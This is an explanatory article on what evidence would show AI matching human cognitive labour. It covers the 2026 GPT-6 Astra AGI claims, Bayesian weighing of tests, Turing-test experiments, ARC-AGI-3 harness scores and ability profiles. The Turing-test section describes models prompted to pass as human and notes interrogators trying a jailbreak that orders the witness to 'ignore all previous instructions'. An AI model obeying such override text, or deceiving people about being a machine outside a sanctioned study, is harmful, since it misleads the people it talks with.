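# What would count as convincing evidence that AI will soon match or exceed human cognitive labour

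## What the claim says and how evidence can bear on it

Cognitive labour is paid work that produces thought, judgement or information and that a person could do through a computer. It includes programming, accountancy, translation and most legal research, but not plumbing. Researchers, company heads and economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will soon match or exceed people at this work, and about what evidence would show it. Some would be convinced by a machine that holds up under long and hostile questioning in a Turing-style conversation test. Others are waiting for a robot that can work in an unfamiliar home, for an original discovery, or for office jobs to disappear in visible numbers. Each of these is a criterion, meaning an observation that someone says would lead them to accept the claim.

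### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two of the best-known people in the industry said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The term usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now", though he would not say whether it began with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a firmer statement from him, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

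Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Huang had given a definition before, though. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, which counts the September post as his third such declaration. The post did not mention that test. On an earnings call shortly before it, he had called the whole milestone senseless (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

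The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's in 1950. Astra had scored close to the maximum on one version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but nobody had tried it on many of the others. The society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

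### What the words mean

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this definition requires evidence from the labour market as well as test scores, and a decision about whether "most" work includes manual work. Transformative AI is instead defined by its consequences. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy described it as AI that precipitates "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky narrows this to systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

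AGI and transformative AI are not necessarily the same. An AI that was good only at research might transform the world while remaining a poor teacher or negotiator. A system that matched people at everything but cost more to run than their salaries would be AGI on most definitions but would change the world rather little.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. Some count tasks performed, and others count human labour replaced. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems on how well and how widely they perform, and it placed the language models of its day at a first level called "Emerging AGI". Thirty-three researchers defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, which they broke down using a standard psychometric theory of human mental abilities. They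 found that AI systems were uneven, strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, rejects performance as the measure and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills at tasks it has not met.

Aguilera Briones tested one strong claim against each of these families of definitions, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions that count performance on tasks. It failed under those based on a scheme of capabilities, a psychometric profile or efficient learning, and it could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise has no bearing on whether Astra qualifies. It does show that two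 people who agree on every fact about a system can still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI if they use different definitions.

Much of the argument in September also came from confusing how general a system is with how good it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas can say that AGI came years ago, "when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, doesn't call the same models AGI because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first.

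### Five claims inside one

"AI will soon match or exceed human cognitive labour" bundles together several statements, and evidence may reach one of them years before it reaches another:

- AI can do particular tasks as well as the people paid to do them.
- It can do so across most of the tasks that make up cognitive labour.
- It does them reliably, at a cost an employer would accept.
- Employers use it in place of people.
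- All this will happen soon.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, mostly measure ability on single tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that even impressive performance on individual and often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. It also matters whether the abilities belong to one system. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society notes, an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it, so Astra should not be credited with the solution. This distinction matters a good deal for AGI, which is a property of one system, but less for cognitive labour, since a firm can buy two models as easily as one, provided that a person or program can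 send each job to the right model.

Reliability and cost are easy to overlook because a test usually records only whether the job got done. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to transfer some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he spent three hours "babysitting" it. A benchmark would count this as a success, even though an employer would have paid for three hours of an economist's time as well as the software. This is one anecdote about a superseded model, so it proves little about current ones.

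Even after AI becomes able to do a job, firms can take years to use it in place of people, because they have to rearrange work, satisfy regulators and persuade customers. Economists call this spread of a technology through firms diffusion. A company may also cut staff too early because its managers expect AI to do the work, and find out afterwards that it cannot.

"Soon" is too vague to test without a date, and the date experts give depends heavily on which claim they are asked about. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median of 2047 for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys put a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only at 2116. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because the later date was for when occupations *could* be automated, not when they would be. Karnofsky, looking at a similar gap in an earlier survey,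 concluded that the respondents "weren't thinking very hard about the questions".

### How far an observation should move a belief

Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 20% and then learns that an AI has passed some test. How far they should move depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is

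new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

If the pass is twice as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. If it is ten times as likely, they become 10 to 4, or 71%. If it is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the odds stay at 1 to 4, however remarkable the pass looks.

Huang's post comes close to that last case. He had made the same declaration in March about earlier systems, and his company sells the chips, so he would probably have written it whether or not Astra deserved the name. He may be right, but the post is weak evidence that he is.

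A pass and a failure on the same test can carry different weight as evidence. Suppose AI would pass a test with 90% probability if the claim were true and 45% if it were false. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 33%. A failure has a ratio of about 0.18 (10% divided by 55%), which lowers it from 20% to roughly 4%. Easy tests tend to behave like this, which is one reason sceptics and enthusiasts can both be right about the same benchmark, since a pass can be weak evidence for the claim even when a failure would have been strong evidence against it.

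People most often go wrong when they combine several passes. The ratios of separate observations multiply if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, some of the results don't help us predict the others. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that works wherever a computer can check the answer. Its model then passes a mathematics contest, a programming test and a puzzle game, all of which it would have failed without the method. Suppose also that the laboratory had an 80% chance of finding the method if the claim about cognitive labour is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Each pass alone then has a ratio of 2. Because all three depend on the method, the probability of seeing them together is also 80% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Their combined ratio is therefore still 2, which raises a prior of 20% to 33%. Multiplying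 the three ratios as if the passes were independent would give 8 and wrongly raise the prior to 67%.

Real tests usually overlap only in part, so passing a second one usually adds some evidence. How much it adds depends on what the second test requires that the first did not. Three tests of written reasoning with checkable answers probably share most of their causes of success, whereas a test of written reasoning and a month of unsupervised work in an accounts department share fewer.

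### How a criterion can mislead

A criterion gives a false positive when it is met even though the claim is false. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, using techniques that were of little use for anything but chess. Some people had expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to do this. If the claim is true but the criterion is not met, the result is a false negative. Software could be able to do every desk job in the country while robots still can't empty a dishwasher without breaking plates, so anyone who waits for a capable robot may accept the claim too late.

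People can also make the mistake of waiting for evidence that arrives too late. In January 2020 hospitals were not overflowing and schools were open, but reported COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially from a small base. Karnofsky uses this example to show that a strange future can be visible in a trend before there is any sign of it in daily life. Case counts were a leading indicator, meaning they appeared before the change they pointed to, while school closures were a lagging indicator that appeared only afterwards. Large job losses would be a lagging indicator of what AI can do, so they would be persuasive but of little use as a warning.

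A test also needs construct validity, which means that it measures the ability it is named after. Tests made for people rely on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who plays strong chess can also tell a dog from a cat, but Karnofsky notes that computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably sort pictures of the two animals. A law exam has the same weakness when the candidate is a machine. A human graduate who earns a good mark can usually also read a client's letter and remember last week's meeting, but for software those abilities have to be established separately.

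### Whether anyone can name the sign beforehand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He started from an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students were filling out questionnaires. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, but that an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

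Yudkowsky thought the signs of AGI would always be ambiguous. Even people close to the work can misjudge how near success is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also described a selection effect. People are unsure how much intelligence any given feat requires, and the impressive feats that machines manage first will tend to be those where people had overestimated it. Each success is therefore partly evidence about AI and partly evidence that the task was easier than it looked, which moves the likelihood ratio of early successes towards 1.

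Yudkowsky's best evidence was an exchange at a conference, where a panel of eminent researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One named the robot unloading the dishwasher, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky thought that people who could not say what their view ruled out over two years should not be confident about ten.

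He allowed one exception, an actual running AGI. After September 2026, even that exception seems too generous. The president of the company that built Astra said he thinks AGI may already exist, and people responded by arguing about how to define it.

Still, his argument is mainly about agreement, and a person can learn from evidence without anyone else agreeing. Someone at 20% can write down that a particular result by a particular date would take them to 50%, which commits them to a likelihood ratio of 4, and what they would conclude if the date passed without it. Yudkowsky asked the panel for exactly this. Karnofsky's partial reply is to track quantities that change steadily, such as the size and cost of AI models, much as a thermometer shows water heating before it bubbles. He does not think "impressiveness" can be tracked this way, because he has often heard one AI researcher call a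 new result huge while another called it a minor advance.

Criteria written down in advance also have problems. Marcus has pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet. Forrester complains that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that Marcus had earlier helped to write a different definition. The complaint is fair, and Forrester could make it only because both the list and the definition had been written down. The harder problem is that once a test is famous, laboratories train for it, and a pass becomes likely whether or not the wider claim is true. Keeping the test items secret until the test is run helps, though a laboratory can still build practice material of the same kind.

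## Turing-style tests

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer directly. If its meaning depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, it would have to be settled by a survey "such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd (quoted in *How and Why ChatGPT Failed the Turing Test*, 2023). He replaced the question with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be her, and has to work out which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. In the version researchers now treat as standard, the hidden players are a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

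Turing meant the game to show whether a machine could equal the "intellectual capacities of a man", as Jones and Bergen (2026) recount in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The interrogator could raise almost any subject, and Turing expected questions about mathematics, chess and poetry. If the interrogator couldn't tell the machine from a person, he argued, nobody would have grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. The often-quoted pass mark of five minutes' conversation and a 70% chance of a correct identification comes from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was not his criterion, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

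### The San Diego experiments

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran their study at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

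The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included some recent news and the instructions that the human players had seen. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

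The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

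In each game, an interrogator had to choose which of two participants, one person and one machine, was human. If interrogators couldn't tell them apart, they would choose the machine half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73% of games. A rate of 50% could also come from bored interrogators clicking at random, so ELIZA was included as a check. Interrogators chose it well below half the time, so they were paying enough attention to spot a weak machine.

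A rate far above 50% is an odd way to pass, because it shows that the conversations contained clues that the interrogators misread. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 with the persona would have given the right answer in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that if two humans competed, one would probably seem more human than the other. They also suggest that the human participants might have matched the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. In their view, a witness wins by fitting the interrogator's idea of a human, which a model can do better than many people.

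To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games with 205 new participants, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant, but interrogators again could not reliably tell either GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass in a three-party test, which University of Helsinki researchers ran in Finnish with around 66 participants, most of whom already used language models.

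### What the judges paid attention to

Few interrogators used the game as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something were among the most accurate. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Bergen as saying that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

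Turing-style tests have a serious construct validity problem as evidence about labour, because they reward behaviour that employers don't want. A model does better if it hides its knowledge, makes occasional typing errors and replies slowly, while an employer wants the opposite. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages so that they would arrive at a plausible speed. Their interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o could summarise a contract or write a working program and ELIZA could do neither, so the test tells us very little about who could do an office job.

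The result bears directly on work done through brief exchanges. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, and they expect models that pass it to take over the parts of jobs that consist of such exchanges. That inference is reasonable for a first reply to a customer, but not for looking up the customer's account and correcting the bill.

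### What would make the test harder

Results depend heavily on the test's design. In *Human or Not*, an online game with more than 1.5 million players, each person chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a human or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. A player in this format can go wrong simply by assuming that nearly everyone is human. The three-party game avoids this problem because the judge talks to both a human and a bot and knows that one of them is a bot.

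Longer conversations should help the interrogator, because a machine has to keep an invented life consistent and the interrogator can return to an earlier answer. Tripling the time to fifteen minutes made no visible difference in San Diego, but extra time is little help if interrogators spend it on small talk. How they use the time probably matters more. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as ordering the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few did either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to choose them. Participants also weren't told after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve.

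Expert judges are the natural next step. In these studies, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them, but this is weak evidence about specialists because Jones and Bergen did not recruit any. The choice of human opponents matters too. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, takes a high-quality test to mean one with AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human players, and hours for each interview. A machine could not win against such opponents by feigning ignorance, because it would have to derive any equation that the human could derive when asked.

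The persona prompt is harder to judge. Jones and Bergen argue that every system needs instructions, and that without any a language model would fail trivially by admitting what it is. But the minimal prompt told the models their exact goal, and with it both fell below 40%. They could adopt a persona someone had written for them, but couldn't work out a suitable one themselves. Employers are often paying for someone to work out how to reach a goal, so a test without coaching is more informative about labour.

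### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The best-known attempt at a stricter test is a bet between Mitchell Kapor, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The loser's $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The two men published their rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

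Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The computer has to convince two of the three judges that it is human, as the Daily Dot explained in 2014. Only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges can decide the bet, according to the Manifold page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

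The bet is still open, and the San Diego results can't settle it. A 2014 test couldn't settle it either, though its organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. That test used five-minute chats and set a 30% success rate as the target. Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript to show why. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Forecasters disagree about whether he will win. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave him an 85% chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A month later, Manifold's users put the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 52%, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Both forecasts are older than the strongest current models.

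The wager's format is demanding except that it yields few verdicts. One trial produces three verdicts on the computer, whereas the San Diego study produced 254 on GPT-4.5 with the persona. If a system had only a 23% chance of fooling each judge, which was ELIZA's rate, and the judges decided independently, it would still fool at least two of the three about 13% of the time. Over five separate trials, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 51%. Two-hour interviews should push the chance of fooling any one judge far below 23% for a system that weak, but a single narrow pass could still be due to luck.

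### Ng's test of doing the job

At the start of 2026 Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, proposed a version of the Turing test without the deception. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* he argues that the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. His "Turing-AGI test" therefore resembles a remote job. The candidate, either a computer program or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

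A machine could identify itself at the start and still pass, because the judge no longer has to decide who is human. Its speed and broad knowledge, which it had to conceal in Turing's game, would help it. It would also have to do things that a chat never requires, such as operating unfamiliar software, remembering what a supervisor said two days earlier, and finishing the task. The judge doesn't reveal the task beforehand, which makes it harder for laboratories to train for it.

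A reader on the company's forum, in *The Batch*, doubts that any test designed by a human can be novel enough to stop a machine from relying on known patterns. That objection has little force for a claim about labour, because much paid work consists of applying known patterns to new cases.

A bigger weakness is that the test covers only one job, chosen by one judge. An AI trained on millions of recorded support calls might do well in a call centre and badly in an accounts department, so passing once would not show that it could do cognitive labour in general. A few days are also too short to prove that an AI can learn on the job, which means acquiring lasting new skills after training has ended. It might keep the week's instructions and feedback in its working text and lose them once the test was over. Trials on samples of paid work already measure parts of what Ng wants to test, usually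 over much less time.

### Whether imitation is enough

In February 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the San Diego experiments) and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that "the evidence is clear" that AI already has human-level intelligence and that no further test was needed. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They required breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each, but not perfection or a mind built like a human's.

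They argued that we never see another person's intelligence directly, so we infer it from what the person says and does, and that this evidence accumulates without any single test being decisive. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence." We do, but weaker evidence is enough for people because a person who has some cognitive abilities usually has the others, which may not be true of a model.

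The philosopher Edward Feser objected to the whole approach in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), arguing that a good definition has to separate the real thing from an imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't prove that he has found gold, because pyrite fits the definition too, and Feser thinks the *Nature* definition fails in the same way. For him, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and the ability to do mathematics or science follows from that.

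He goes further and says we already know that AI is only an imitation because we know how it works. In the same way, we know that Penn and Teller's tricks aren't real magic, however good they become, because they rely on sleight of hand and illusion. Following the philosopher John Searle, he argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so more data would make the imitation more convincing without adding any understanding. If he's right, no conversation, however long, could show that a machine is intelligent.

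One of Feser's readers asked in the comments whether there is any specific thing that computers will never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, Feser could be right about minds even if machines did every desk job in the country, so his conclusion would not be evidence for or against AI soon matching human cognitive labour. If there is, trials of real work can test his view. Feser says that AI programs can often be "tripped up" because they don't grasp what words mean, but he also allows that further refinement might fix such errors. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, William Briggs, a critic who accepts Feser's argument, still wants a practical task that both camps would agree on beforehand.

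The *Nature* side therefore addresses the more relevant question, because a company that orders a translation is paying for a translation. But someone who pays a counsellor may want to be understood by another person, and in that case a system without a mind would provide a worse service. The *Nature* argument still falls well short of establishing the labour claim, because its definition of intelligence leaves out reliability and cost.

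### What each kind of pass would show

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, passed the short Turing test with coaching. This shows that a machine can seem human to a stranger for five or fifteen minutes. A machine could do this without being able to hold down any job, so another pass should hardly change anyone's view of whether AI will soon match human cognitive labour.

A pass under something like the wager's rules, with expert judges and without coaching, would be much better evidence. In two hours a judge could teach the machine a new card game, set it a tax problem and return to both later. A pass would show breadth and sustained reasoning in text. A failure would be weaker evidence, because judges might identify a machine that prepares flawless accounts if it contradicts itself about its school days. Suppose the machine would have a 50% chance of passing if AI could soon match human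 cognitive labour, and a 10% chance if it couldn't. A pass would then raise a 20% estimate that AI could soon do so to about 56%, while a failure would lower it only to about 12%.

A machine that completed several days of work to a professional standard would directly demonstrate the claimed ability, at least for that job. To support the wider claim, judges would have to test it on many jobs drawn at random from all cognitive labour, mark the results without knowing who produced them, and count the cost of supervision and mistakes. A failure would also be informative, because the machine could not fail merely for seeming unlike a person, as it can in a standard Turing test.

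## Puzzle, exam and cognitive-profile tests

Unlike the Turing test, benchmarks don't need a judge, which makes it easy to compare two models. But if a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include the test problems or close variants of them. Some designers respond by writing puzzles that can't be solved from memory. Others adapt the methods psychologists use to test people, measuring many abilities separately so that a model's strengths don't hide its weaknesses.

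### Puzzles that reading doesn't help with

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems stayed below 20% for five years, until models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024. A harder set followed in March 2025. Within about a year, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both sets as effectively saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for the puzzles to separate them.

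The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, then switched from grid puzzles to games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games draw only on basic ideas such as gravity and the persistence of objects. They kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

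Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. The rule is

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²,

where the human figure is the median for the people who finished that level. An AI that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 earns 1%. One that takes twice as many moves as the person keeps only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Later levels count for more: in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. The rule follows from Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in picking up new skills, and it penalises a program that simply tries everything. But only moves count, so a model can think for as long as its owner will pay.

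ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", which could be mistaken for the average person's score. The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten on each game, and kept only the games that at least two people finished. People finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%), according to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of fourteen finished the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. A system could therefore outscore the average tester while still scoring well below 100%.

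### One model, two harnesses

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

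*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two arrangements under which ARC Prize now reports results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model decide what to write down for later turns. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 99.9% on the adapter, and still scored 96.7% there with the reasoning setting at "none".

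The Standard figures are the ones to use for comparing models, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage, like much other reporting, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%.

The result with the adapter is more relevant to a claim about labour, since an employer would buy Astra with its memory features switched on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. That is a good reason to leave the result out of a ranking of models, but it doesn't reduce what Astra can do. The use of an adapter would matter more if the software, and not the model, contained the solution. In early trials, researchers built harnesses around three public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from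 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a third. Astra's adapter uses general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT, so it is much less open to this objection.

People play these games by looking at a picture, whereas the models receive each board as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. If so, the very low scores in March understated how well models could reason. ARC Prize had concluded from the 97.1% result that perception wasn't the obstacle, because a model that couldn't read the board would be unlikely to win. But that harness let the model run its own code on the record of the game, which may have helped it read the board as well as plan.

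On the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize had also written that people could declare AGI once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", but it declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturation wouldn't be proof. A reason it gave, unrelated to harnesses, is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the world is open-ended. An office worker, for example, deals with customers who change their minds and projects whose success nobody has defined. ARC Prize's full definition of AGI is the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 private games are a small sample of those skills.

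Cost is another reason the result doesn't establish the labour claim. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The ratio was smaller in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 cost $27 per puzzle in its cheaper mode and a person cost about $5, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The puzzles were much shorter then, so the two ratios don't show a trend.

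### Profiles of many abilities

Both harnesses deal with memory during a single game, so they don't show whether Astra would remember the game a week later. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that ability separately in *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They gave each ability 10 points out of 100 and defined a score of 100% as AGI.

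| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
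| Storing long-term memories | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, so their total scores are not direct evidence about Astra. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be bizarre in a person.

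Suppose a later system scores 90% overall but still 0% on storing memories. Memory storage carries 10 of the 100 points, so the system must have full marks on everything else. Another system could get the same total by scoring 9 out of 10 on every ability. If a manager in an accounts office tells both systems on Monday that one client always pays in euros, the second will probably remember on Tuesday, but the first will have to be told again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call the first system's deficit "amnesia" and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a simple sum can hide a failure that limits everything else.

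The choice of weights also matters. Suppose half of a job consisted of using things learned on that job, and the other nine abilities shared the remaining half. On a scale weighted to match, the forgetful system would score 50%, while the even one would still score 90%.

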